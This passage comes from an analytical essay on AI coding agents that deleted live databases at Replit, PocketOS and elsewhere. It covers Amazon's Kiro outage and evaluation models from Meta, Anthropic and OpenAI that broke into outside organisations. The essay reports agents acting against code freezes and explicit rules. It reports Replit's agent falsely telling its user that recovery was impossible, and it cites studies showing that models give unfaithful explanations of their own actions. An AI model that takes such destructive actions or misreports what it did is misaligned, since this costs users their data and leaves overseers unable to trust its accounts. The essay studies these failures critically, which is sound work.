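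Press coverage can't fill this gap, because the reports all derive from the same posts. For a reader who has already seen the original post, a copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, since an outlet would quote Yue's remark whether or not she had become careless. Suppose again that one admission of carelessness has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises the probability of loosening from 40% to about 63%. Someone who counted three copies as three independent admissions would multiply the odds by 2.5³, or about 15.6, and get a probability of about 91% instead.

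The table sets out what is known about each case. "Corroborated" means that a record independent of the user's later statement supports the claim.

| Incident | Relaxation the user claims | Dated? | Corroborated? | Not mentioned in the available account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | None; he reports a tightening, the code freeze | Freeze in force by 18 July | No relaxation to corroborate; earlier posts confirm that the run was already troubled | Permission settings and any changes to them |
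| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Overconfidence after success on a test inbox | Only as "weeks" | No; copies confirm the wording alone | When she connected the real inbox, and how closely she had checked the test runs |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Over-reliance on the agent; in the later interview, permission checks switched off | Delegation on 26 February; no date for the permission mode | No | How he had supervised earlier Terraform work |
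| PocketOS, April 2026 | None on his own side | No | No relaxation to corroborate | His approval settings, the date he stored the token, and the reason for the old backup |

Crane's post would look much the same whether he had kept every prompt switched on from the first day or removed them one at a time, so the lack of any recorded changes doesn't show that he made none. The two self-critical accounts should not count for much more. They use words that suggest loosening, but the only step in them that can be dated is Grigorev's delegation of Terraform, which came on the evening of the failure and did harm almost at once.

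### Why people publish

Users may write about an incident to warn others, put pressure on a vendor, attract attention or protect their reputation, often for several of these reasons at once. Readers can't tell which reason mattered most, but they can look at the purpose the writer stated and consider what an honest person with that purpose would tend to leave out.

Crane is open about wanting the vendors to act. He asks reporters to contact him, says he has consulted lawyers and writes that there will be more victims "unless this gets airtime". A post meant to get a hosting company to change its tokens will naturally focus on the tokens, and he would have little reason to describe his own approval settings in it, even if they were faultless.

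Grigorev told Nolan that he hoped people would learn from his mistakes. A writer with that aim has reason to focus on faults that can be fixed, and his newsletter pairs each fault with a safeguard. The same issue also carries news of his courses and events, as newsletters usually do. One Hacker News commenter called the post an admission of incompetence and a poor content strategy, while a reader of the newsletter praised its honesty. Writers who admit an error can't be sure in advance whether doing so will help or hurt them.

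Grigorev teaches Terraform and Yue works on keeping AI systems under control, so their mistakes were embarrassing to admit. People often trust embarrassing admissions more, and since neither gained obvious credit from the mistake, there is some reason to think both are sincere. The main doubt is whether they are right about what caused the mistakes. Yue can honestly believe that good weeks made her careless and still be wrong about what she would have done without them.

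Self-blame can also be the more comfortable explanation, because someone who was careless can resolve to be careful. That remedy isn't available when an agent drops an instruction for reasons nobody understands, and Yue admitted she hadn't figured out why hers did. Whether this influenced her choice of words is unknown.

### Where the accounts are strong

The accounts are much better evidence about how the damage happened than about the months before it. Outsiders can check several of the weaknesses they describe without relying on the memory of the person who lost the data. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Grigorev was surprised to find that deleting his database had also deleted the automatic backups, and a Hacker News commenter who reports having worked at AWS confirmed that this is the default.

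These accounts are also good evidence that written or spoken instructions failed to stop the agents. Lemkin had announced a freeze, Yue had told the agent to wait, and Crane's project had rules against destructive commands, but all three describe an agent that acted anyway. The reasons may differ, and in Yue's case the instruction may no longer have been in the agent's working text, but the accounts show that relying on such an instruction as the only barrier is risky.

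Finally, the accounts can show what someone believed at the time, if the person's actions fit the belief. Grigorev writes that he thought the agent was removing duplicates. He had stopped it an hour earlier over an unexpected list, and he fetched the missing file from his old computer, as someone would who thought its absence was the problem. He would therefore probably have approved the last command even with every prompt switched on. The safeguards he added afterwards include backups that neither Terraform nor deleting the database can remove. Those would protect him whether his trust in the agent had grown over months or had been there from the beginning.

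## What vendors' statements disclose and withhold

Some of the dates missing from users' accounts are probably still on a vendor's servers. Crane didn't say when PocketOS created the token that its agent later found in a file. Railway issued the token, so it should have a record of the date, which is the earliest the token could have been in that file. Replit should also have a record of when its agent first became able to run database commands.

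Vendors also know things that a single user can't find out. Server logs show which commands arrived and whose credentials they used. Release histories show when a default changed and for which customers. Support staff hear from many people with the same problem, whereas Lemkin and Yue each experienced one failure.

Publishing this information can expose a company to lawsuits, official scrutiny and lost sales. If a company writes that it had known about a gap since March, a customer who lost data in May can quote the sentence in court. Crane had already consulted lawyers when he posted. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, another AI company. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had $35.6 billion in revenue in a single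 quarter, and GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* points out that it sells AI agents to its customers, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome.

A vendor can protect itself without lying. Like the two members of the online shop's team, it can choose which true facts to include.

### Fixes without a starting date

Within days of Lemkin losing his database, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion "unacceptable", according to Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the more informative part of his reply. Replit had started to separate development and live databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically", and was working on a planning or chat-only mode that would let users discuss changes without risking their code.

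The lack of separation between databases already looked like a weakness in the original product. The plan for a chat-only mode suggests another, that the product had no setting to enforce Lemkin's code freeze.

But Masad did not say when the weakness began. Suppose that Replit's agent could at first only write code, and that the company let it run database commands after several months without serious trouble. Lemkin would have lost his data in the same way, and Masad could have announced the same fix in the same words. There is no public evidence that this happened. But announcing a fix can hide the fact that the vendor had loosened the agent's restrictions, since the announcement establishes only that the gap existed on the day of the failure.

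Railway gave more history when it responded to the PocketOS deletion. Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, that Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, had "always" carried out any authenticated command. Until that week, storage volumes deleted through the API were gone at once, while a person who deleted one from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had now added the same delay to the API. It also announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) on 1 May, a week after PocketOS lost its database.

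An older document supports Railway's use of "always", though the word could also be convenient for the company, because a weakness that was there from the start is less embarrassing than a safeguard it removed. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how the company extended its 48-hour delay from whole projects to volumes. The code in that document deletes a volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay. Railway had therefore tightened its protection before the incident, but the improvement didn't cover the route that PocketOS's agent took.

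Railway's two announcements omit an earlier loss. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost live data. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and a Railway employee replied that the command deletes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The reply has no exact date but probably came before PocketOS lost its data. Railway's announcements link the change to an AI agent, but this customer wrote "I deleted the wrong one", so the API's lack of a 48-hour window was evidently dangerous for people as well.

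Railway's leadership may not have known about that exchange. According to Crane, the chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded to news of the deletion with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Cooper may have meant the instant loss of a volume, which his support staff knew was possible.

Months before the PocketOS deletion, at least one customer had overestimated the protection the delay gave. In *Accidental deletions of live environment*, a thread from around the end of 2025 or earlier, ebuka101 expected the delay to cover an entire deleted environment, and Railway replied that its blog post had never promised that. The thread concerns a different gap, so it doesn't show that Railway had ignored warnings about this one.

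Railway recovered PocketOS's data but hasn't explained whether it could have recovered the April customer's too. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for everyone, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The April customer had asked whether any backup on Railway's side could restore the lost volume, and the employee's reply in that thread mentions none.

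Abdelwahab was more open about the token's broad access. He admitted that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process made the broad kind the easiest to create. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes Railway as appearing "to admit some culpability". Abdelwahab didn't say when the narrower tokens became available or when PocketOS created its token. If the narrower ones came later, PocketOS could not have chosen one.

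### Blaming the user's settings

Amazon blamed a user's settings for an AWS outage in December 2025, although the user was one of its own engineers. When a vendor gives this explanation, readers may assume that the user had relaxed the settings.

According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a 13-hour outage followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

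After the report appeared in February 2026, Amazon published a rebuttal. The company attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it.

Amazon referred to "broader permissions than expected" but didn't say when the role was misconfigured. The role may have been too broad since it was created, which would be an original weakness, or someone may have widened it to save time weeks before the incident without causing trouble, which would be prior loosening. The remark about Kiro's default may also lead readers to think the engineer had switched off the prompts. Amazon didn't claim this, and the engineer may instead have approved the change when Kiro asked.

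The Financial Times' other sources suggest that Amazon itself may have loosened a control. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers in this outage and an earlier one hadn't needed a second person's approval, though they normally would. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for access to live systems among the safeguards it added afterwards. If engineers needed a second approval for their own changes but not for changes made through an agent, Amazon had relaxed its review when it let them use agents. Blaming the engineer would then hide the company's decision. But the exception may have existed since Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025, which would make it a single change rather than a gradual decline.

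These employees also knew the outcome when they spoke, and one called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Some were sceptical of AI tools, which Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use for coding every week, so they may have had their own reasons to blame the agent.

A vendor's statement that blames the user's settings is weak evidence that the user had relaxed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vendors blame the settings in 80% of incidents where the user had relaxed them and in 60% of those where the user hadn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.33, so a reader who had thought there was a 40% chance that the user had relaxed the settings should raise that to only 47%.

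### Treating each incident as separate

Amazon's comments on the earlier outage changed over time. Three employees told the Financial Times that the outage had involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. Amazon first said that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, the company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

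All these statements can be true, but someone who read only the rebuttal would probably conclude there had been one incident. An investigator looking for drift would care less about which division had the earlier outage than about whether the engineers who used Kiro in December knew about it, because if they did, they carried on after a warning.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious outages of Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone deleted this reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon wrote publicly that the outages were "separate, unrelated operational issues". Only one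 had involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Whoever deleted the reference may have been hiding a pattern or correcting a mistaken draft. Amazon notes that the Financial Times corrected some of its own claims. However, Roytburg cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which the senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. His note fits the explanation that safeguards were weak from the start better than the explanation that they were loosened later. But if the outages were related, Amazon would discourage people from putting them in order and checking for either explanation by calling them unrelated.

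Meta also treated a wider problem as a single event in its account of a break-in during testing. On 5 August 2026, the company confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who attributed the hack to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the outside company that ran the test. The misconfiguration gave the model internet access. A source familiar with the situation called it a rare problem in the setup.

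Yet Irregular told CNN that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, after Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. OpenAI also acknowledged, according to the news site The Record, that a misconfiguration by Irregular had let an OpenAI model reach the internet and compromise a website. Irregular's errors had therefore affected three of the largest AI developers.

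Meta may be right about the misconfiguration, but naming its partner draws attention away from Meta's own checks. In its statement to reporters, Meta didn't give the date of the break-in or of the misconfiguration, or say whether its staff used to confirm that test machines were offline and later stopped. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts.

More is known about Anthropic's incidents. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, dates the earliest to April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online until they added monitoring. The tests also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its publicly available models. If the machines were online from the first test, a weakness went unnoticed throughout the long quiet period. If a later change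 connected them, an investigator would want to know who approved it and why.

Irregular had its own reputation to protect. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* reports that the company raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are clients. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment), and said that no issues remained open, although its audit was still under way. Woodward, an outside expert, told The Record that Irregular's post on the incidents did not give dates, identify who was responsible for each fix or set criteria for verifying improvements, and that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

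### Reasons to give vendors some credit

Vendors can be right about a user's mistake. PocketOS kept a powerful token where an agent could find it, and if an AWS engineer's role was too broad, a script could have done the same damage as Kiro. Vendors can also correct users' accounts. Crane believed his recent backups were gone, and Railway was better placed to find out that they weren't.

Companies often make their first statements before they know much. Cooper reacted to Crane's public messages soon after the deletion, and Masad's team worked over a weekend to respond to Lemkin. It can be prudent for a first statement to omit when a gap arose, because the company may later have to withdraw a guessed date. The omission is harder to excuse once staff have had time to check. Confidentiality is another legitimate reason to withhold details. Abdelwahab doesn't name PocketOS in his post, and a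 host that published its customers' settings would soon lose their trust.

Some companies have also disclosed damaging facts that outsiders might never have discovered. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic may have felt some pressure to look for such cases because OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was already public, but no victim had forced it to disclose them. Amazon blamed an engineering team's error for the March outage that involved an AI tool, but also conceded that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

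Such admissions deserve more weight than a vendor's criticism of its users, because they expose the company to blame. But a company can describe an incident candidly and still leave out what happened in the months before it.

### What vendors have to report

The law does little to fill these gaps. The few rules on reporting AI incidents are in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, and none of them require the reports to be published. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction even encouraged voluntary reporting. Mengesha and colleagues describe two reporting routes in the EU's AI Act. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. Businesses that only use such a model don't have to report to the AI Office. A report can lead to an investigation, but the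 definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so some companies it will eventually cover don't have to report yet.

The lost databases at Replit and PocketOS would probably fall outside all these rules. California's law is more likely to cover Meta's break-in, because it applies to security breaches and loss of control by frontier developers, though this depends on how the law defines those terms.

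The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release. The code of practice that accompanies the Act contains a similar requirement for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Neither document specifies a method of analysis. A provider could therefore comply with either requirement without putting its records in chronological order, even if they show a safeguard weakening over several months.

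## What an agent's confession can and cannot know

An agent writes its account of an incident afterwards, and the account's value depends on the information available to the model at that point. People naturally ask the agent what happened because it took every step in the run, while users and vendors describe the incident from outside. Its answer can sound like the testimony of the only eyewitness. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* presents a reply that the model composed after the deletion as "the agent on the record, in writing."

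### How a confession arises

The process has four steps:

1. The user asks something like "Why did you delete the database?"
2. The agent's software adds the question to the text that has built up during the run and sends it all to the model.
3. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software usually picks one of the likeliest and adds it to the text.
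4. The model and the software repeat this, one token at a time, until the answer is finished.

The agent generated the command that deleted the database in the same way, and none of these steps looks up a stored reason for it. In a Hacker News discussion of the PocketOS deletion, one reader argued that a model can therefore only construct reasons afterwards, from the session's record. Others objected that many models write out their reasoning before they act and can reread it later. Both points seem right. If the agent wrote "only staging uses this volume" just before the deletion, it can repeat that afterwards. If it wrote nothing, it may have to infer a reason much as an outsider reading the transcript would. Only controlled experiments can show whether a model has any access to its reasons beyond what the transcript provides.

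A user who asks an agent the same question twice can get two different confessions, because the software samples each token from several likely ones. A published confession may be the first answer the user received or the most quotable of several.

The model also writes its account after the outcome is known. By the time Crane asked, the session presumably contained the result of the deletion, and his question probably made clear that the deletion was a disaster. The agent's account can't count as a view from before the outcome was known, any more than the estimates of Fischhoff's students who had read an ending can.

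### What the model has to work from

Products differ in what they send to the model. It often includes:

- the vendor's instructions and any rules the user has written for the project;
- the user's messages in the current session;
- the agent's tool calls and their results, including error messages;
- reasoning text, if the software keeps it;
- notes from earlier sessions, if the agent saves them and loads them again.

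It normally leaves out:

- the full text of earlier sessions;
- who changed a permission, when and why;
- how carefully the user had been reading approval prompts;
- whatever the software cut or condensed during a long run, as Yue believes happened to her instruction to wait;
- events elsewhere, such as the loss that antjanlaban reported to Railway eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

An investigator looking for precautions that were relaxed before an incident would mostly need information that the model doesn't receive. Suppose the online shop's team had asked its agent on 20 May why the customer table was gone. The agent could have found its own script in the session and written that it should have checked which database it was connected to. That account would be accurate, but it would leave out all the precautions the team had relaxed since January.

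An agent with suitable tools could look some of this up, for example in the version history of the settings file. Other people can open that record too, so an investigator should cite it instead of the agent's account.

### The PocketOS confession, clause by clause

Crane writes that he asked the agent why it had done it and copied the reply verbatim, but he does not give the exact wording of his question. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reprints the reply and raises a question about the missing spaces between sentences, which may only be line breaks lost in copying. The claims in the reply fall into three groups.

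| Claim in the confession | Kind of claim | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule told the agent never to guess | Fact about the run | The project's rules and Cursor's instructions |
| The agent ran a destructive command that the user had not requested | Fact about the run | Tool calls and the user's messages |
| The agent did not check whether environments shared the volume, and did not read Railway's documentation | Fact about the run | A complete list of tool calls |
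| "I guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging | Past mental state | Reasoning text from before the command, if any exists |
| "I didn't understand what I was doing" | Past mental state | The same reasoning text |
| The agent should have asked first | Moral verdict | Nothing; it depends on the standard applied |
| "I violated every principle I was given" | Moral verdict | A full list of the principles, and a view on what each required |

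The facts about the run are worth the most, because someone with the transcript can check them without trusting the agent. Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules, which is decent support. But one of the two rules is narrower than the confession suggests. It forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that keeps track of versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume by sending a web request to Railway, which does not involve git. It applied the rule to the deletion by arguing that deleting a volume is "far worse than a force push", a git command that can overwrite other people's work. That argument is sensible, but it makes the violation a matter of interpretation. Someone who relied on the confession might record that a rule against deleting databases had failed, when neither of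 the quoted rules mentions databases.

The list of things the agent didn't do may also be correct, but those omissions matter because of the outcome. An agent leaves many checks undone in any run, and the confession includes the ones that would have mattered this time. Even reading the documentation might not have helped. A Railway employee quoted antjanlaban a sentence from the API documentation, which warns that the command will "permanently delete the volume and all its data." That sentence doesn't mention whether staging and live systems might share a volume.

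"I guessed" could mean that the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked, and the tool calls could support that. It could also mean that the agent had some doubt about the assumption and went ahead anyway. Only text from before the command could support the second meaning, and Crane's post includes none. The agent's claim that it didn't understand what it was doing is also hard to reconcile with its claim that it had a specific belief about what the command would affect.

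The account of the agent's motive has a similar problem. In his summary, Crane writes that the agent decided on its own initiative to "fix" a credential mismatch, and the confession also puts "fix" in quotation marks. He may have taken the motive from the confession, or the agent may have picked up the word from his question. Either way, the two passages are not independent evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* sensibly advised treating the details with caution because the chatbot had reported some of them itself.

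Even if we agree that the agent should have asked first, its moral verdicts add almost nothing to what we know about the incident. It wrote "every principle" but quoted only two rules, and the instructions for a programming agent usually contain many more, most of which it probably followed. The four points after that phrase largely repeat what it had already written.

### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

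Lemkin's agent mixed the same kinds of claim. According to Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025), it admitted to violating directions in a project file called replit.md, which required it to preview all changes and get explicit permission for them. Anyone with the file can check that. When Lemkin probed for reasons, according to Tom's Hardware, the agent said it "panicked instead of thinking".

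In a person, panic means fear as well as hasty action, but a transcript would show only the haste. An investigator could count the checks the agent made between an unexpected result and the destructive command, then compare that with its usual number. If it normally made three and this time made none, "it acted hastily" would be a fair description. "Panicked" adds a cause that nobody can confirm. It also suggests a moment of weakness in an otherwise careful worker, which doesn't fit Lemkin's earlier complaints about fake data and fake reports.

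When someone prompted it for a score, the agent also rated its own catastrophe 95 out of 100 for severity. That number doesn't measure anything unless someone has defined the scale.

The agent's most consequential mistake was about whether the database could be recovered. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent told him a rollback was impossible and "that it had destroyed all database versions." He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The answer depended on what Replit's platform could do, so the agent couldn't settle it by rereading its own commands and needed the platform's documentation or a test. Fortune reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had made up its answer or didn't know the options. He also asked why it had lied, but it could only have lied if it had the correct answer, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

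Some outlets repeated the claim as fact. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" had confirmed an irreversible deletion, apparently referring to screenshots of the agent's replies. Software writes a log as events happen, so calling the agent's confession a log makes a mistaken answer look like a record made at the time.

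Recovering the data can also erase evidence. The Stack quotes a quick-start guide saying that a rollback discards later changes to the "AI conversation context" as well as to the database. A user who wants to know what happened should therefore save a copy of the session first. The correct answer about recovery has also changed since then. Replit's *Data recovery* now lists checkpoint rollback for development databases and a separate point-in-time restore for live ones, with limits that depend on the customer's plan. A model that relies on older information could overstate or understate what can be recovered.

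### How the question shapes the answer

The journalist Benj Edwards argued in August 2025 that a worried question tends to get an answer that matches the worry. If Lemkin asked in alarm whether his data was gone for good, an explanation of why it was gone would have been a likely continuation of the text. This would account for the false claim without assuming any intent to deceive, but testing it would require knowing his exact question.

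Some questions can lead a model to confess to things it didn't do. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, Janelle Shane opened new chats and asked ChatGPT to apologise for things it hadn't done, such as recommending a giraffe as chief executive. It apologised every time in the examples she gives. When she accused it of having told her to plant radishes too late, it explained that it had relied on generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. A gardener would accept that explanation, even though ChatGPT had never given the advice.

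Shane's examples show that a model can give a specific and plausible reason for something it never did, so a reason's plausibility is not evidence that it is true. Her conclusion that such apologies are meaningless goes too far for agents, because an agent, unlike the models in her chats, normally has a record of what happened in its session.

Models can also fail to object to a false premise they could have caught. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how often models push back on a statement when asked to verify it and when it is part of a request for information. It confirms that models answering such requests don't reliably challenge false statements they could identify if asked to verify them. When they do correct a user, they tend to mix the correction with agreement, which makes it easy to miss. They also push back less against a claim attributed to a textbook than against one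 attributed to a friend. The owner of a deleted database may carry authority similar to a textbook's, though that is an extrapolation.

A Hacker News reader posted an excerpt from a session with Railway's own agent. The reader had asked it to enlarge a storage volume, then told it that the data had disappeared and that the volume was moving from Europe to the United States. The agent replied that the configuration still specified Europe and asked what the reader was seeing. The reader repeated that the volume had moved. The agent then stated the move as a fact, although the excerpt shows no new check. The reader may well have been right, but someone who saw only the agent's last reply would think it had confirmed the move independently.

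Results in *Did you lie?* (2026) suggest that the same accusation can get a confession from one model and a denial from another. When asked about four traits it had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to each in 7 or 8 of 40 answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 1 of 40. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since a model can invent citations without special training. The questions also concerned general traits, so the results don't give a rate at which agents falsely admit to particular actions.

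### Invented carelessness and overlooked permissions

A leading question can prompt an agent to say that it had gradually become less careful. Suppose a user writes, after a deletion, "You've been getting sloppier for weeks, haven't you?" The session contains only that day's work, but the agent can easily agree. If it would be just as likely to agree whether or not the earlier work had been sloppy, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. The user might still post the answer as independent confirmation, when it only repeats her own suggestion. The PocketOS confession contains no such claim about earlier weeks, but Crane says only that he asked why the agent had done it.

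A confession can also draw attention away from a loosening of restrictions that did take place. The PocketOS agent blamed its own conduct for everything. It didn't mention the token, created for managing web domains and left in a file, the backups that Railway kept in the same volume, or any approval setting. In a later post quoted by a Hacker News reader, Crane wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in Plan Mode. According to his original post, Cursor markets this mode as read-only until the user approves a plan. If he is right, either the restriction failed or somebody approved something. One reader doubted his claim, while others reported seeing agents make changes in such modes. The confession doesn't help decide between these possibilities, and a reader struck by its self-reproach may not think to ask about them.

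Gizmodo's writer had the opposite reaction, saying that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. That worry is a good reason to check the settings, but the tone of a confession is poor evidence about them. A model that tends to apologise may do so just as forcefully whether the user had removed every safeguard or none.

Promises to improve can mislead people in a similar way. Shane points out that nothing ChatGPT promised about radishes would affect its next conversation. OpenClaw's new "hard rule" about getting approval could influence later sessions only if the software saved it and loaded it again. A user who feels reassured by the promise might leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

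### Using a confession to find evidence

A confession can still direct an investigator to evidence that is otherwise easy to miss. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's ID. One Hacker News reader took this to mean that PocketOS's staging and live systems used the same volume, which Crane never states plainly in the post. The agent may instead have picked the wrong ID. Railway's configuration records should show which systems used that volume. If two did, the date they began sharing it would matter a great deal, because somebody may have stopped separating them after a quiet period to save time or money.

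According to Analytics India Magazine, Replit's agent said that it had panicked after seeing an empty database and had assumed its next command would be safe. We can't verify the panic, but the transcript should show the empty result, where it fell in the sequence of events, and perhaps when it occurred. If the empty result came before the command ran, either something else had already removed the data or the agent had looked in the wrong place. Either finding would change the accepted account of the incident.

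Another Hacker News reader proposed a way to test the causes a model names. An investigator would build a harmless copy of the environment, run the agent until it does something destructive, and ask it why. The investigator would then change whatever the agent blames and see whether destructive actions become rarer. If they do, the change was worth making. The reader thought this would also show that the model had some insight into itself, but a stranger who had read the same transcript might have suggested the same change. To test for that insight, the investigator would have to compare the agent's suggestions with the stranger's.

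Narrow questions are the most likely to produce answers that somebody can check. "Why were you so careless?" presumes fault and invites an explanation that fits. An investigator can instead ask which commands touched the live database and which file supplied its password, both of which the agent can answer from the transcript. The online shop's agent could name the shared settings file, and that file's history would show that a colleague had added the password on 19 May.

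## How accurate models' explanations of themselves are in experiments

An agent's explanation of why it deleted something deserves more trust than someone else's reading of the transcript only if the model has some access to causes that the transcript doesn't show. Psychologists asked a similar question about people decades ago, and many tests of language models resemble their experiments.

### People who explain choices they did not make

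*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by naming a cause that seems plausible, as an observer would, rather than by looking inward.

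The experiment can't show which shoppers were wrong about their reasons. About 25% would have picked the pair on the far right even if position had no effect, so a large share of the 40% who picked it might have done so wherever it lay. The researchers could detect the effect only by comparing many shoppers.

In a 2005 study that gave rise to the term "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

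An agent asked to explain a deletion is in a similar position, because it also works from a record, which somebody could have altered, of what it supposedly did.

### How researchers test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that in fact caused the behaviour, however plausible or implausible it sounds. Nobody can judge this by reading the explanation alone, so researchers usually introduce a cause themselves:

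1. They give a model the same question with and without some added factor.
2. They check whether the factor changes the answer.
3. If it does, they check whether the model's explanation names it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a multiple-choice question after several worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Biases of this kind lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36% across 13 tasks. The models wrote reasoning that supported their wrong answers and systematically failed to mention the bias.

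Turpin's models wrote their reasoning before they answered, whereas an agent explains an incident after it happens. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested after-the-fact explanations from small open models. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence claiming that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. After answering, the model was asked why it had chosen its answer.

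The sentence about the expert raised the share of answers naming the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points on three models, from about 22%. A model that always explained its answers accurately would therefore have mentioned the expert in roughly two thirds of all cases. Three of the four models in the study mentioned the expert in 1.8% of cases or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

A similar omission could mislead an investigator after an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a storage volume because an old project document described it as unused. If the agent then says it acted too hastily, the team may tighten the agent's instructions but leave the document uncorrected, and another agent could make the same mistake.

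When an explanation leaves out the cue, the model may have written it without using the cue, or the cue may have influenced it without being mentioned. To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In the most promising case, a pattern in the activations predicted very accurately which option the cue had named, and altering that pattern affected the explanation step. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels had 61% to 76% as much effect, so most of the apparent influence had little to do with which option the cue named.

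The fourth model passed this control on one measure, but the alterations compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments have not shown a connection between cue and explanation, because the models might use a route that nobody tested.

### Reports of strain, reasons and finished work

Agents also describe their own states, as Replit's agent did when it claimed to have panicked. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, March 2026) tested whether such descriptions depend on an agent's situation or on the wording around it. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, for a new reason each time. With each action, the model rated its strain from 1 to 7. In some runs it also had a tool that supposedly cleared its internal state and restored it to a neutral baseline, but the tool only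 returned a message saying it had done so.

After using this tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A tool that only checked the system's status had much less effect. The reassuring description paired with a neutral message produced about the same drop as the full version. At least two of the four models still showed the drop when instructed to ignore such language and rate only progress on the task.

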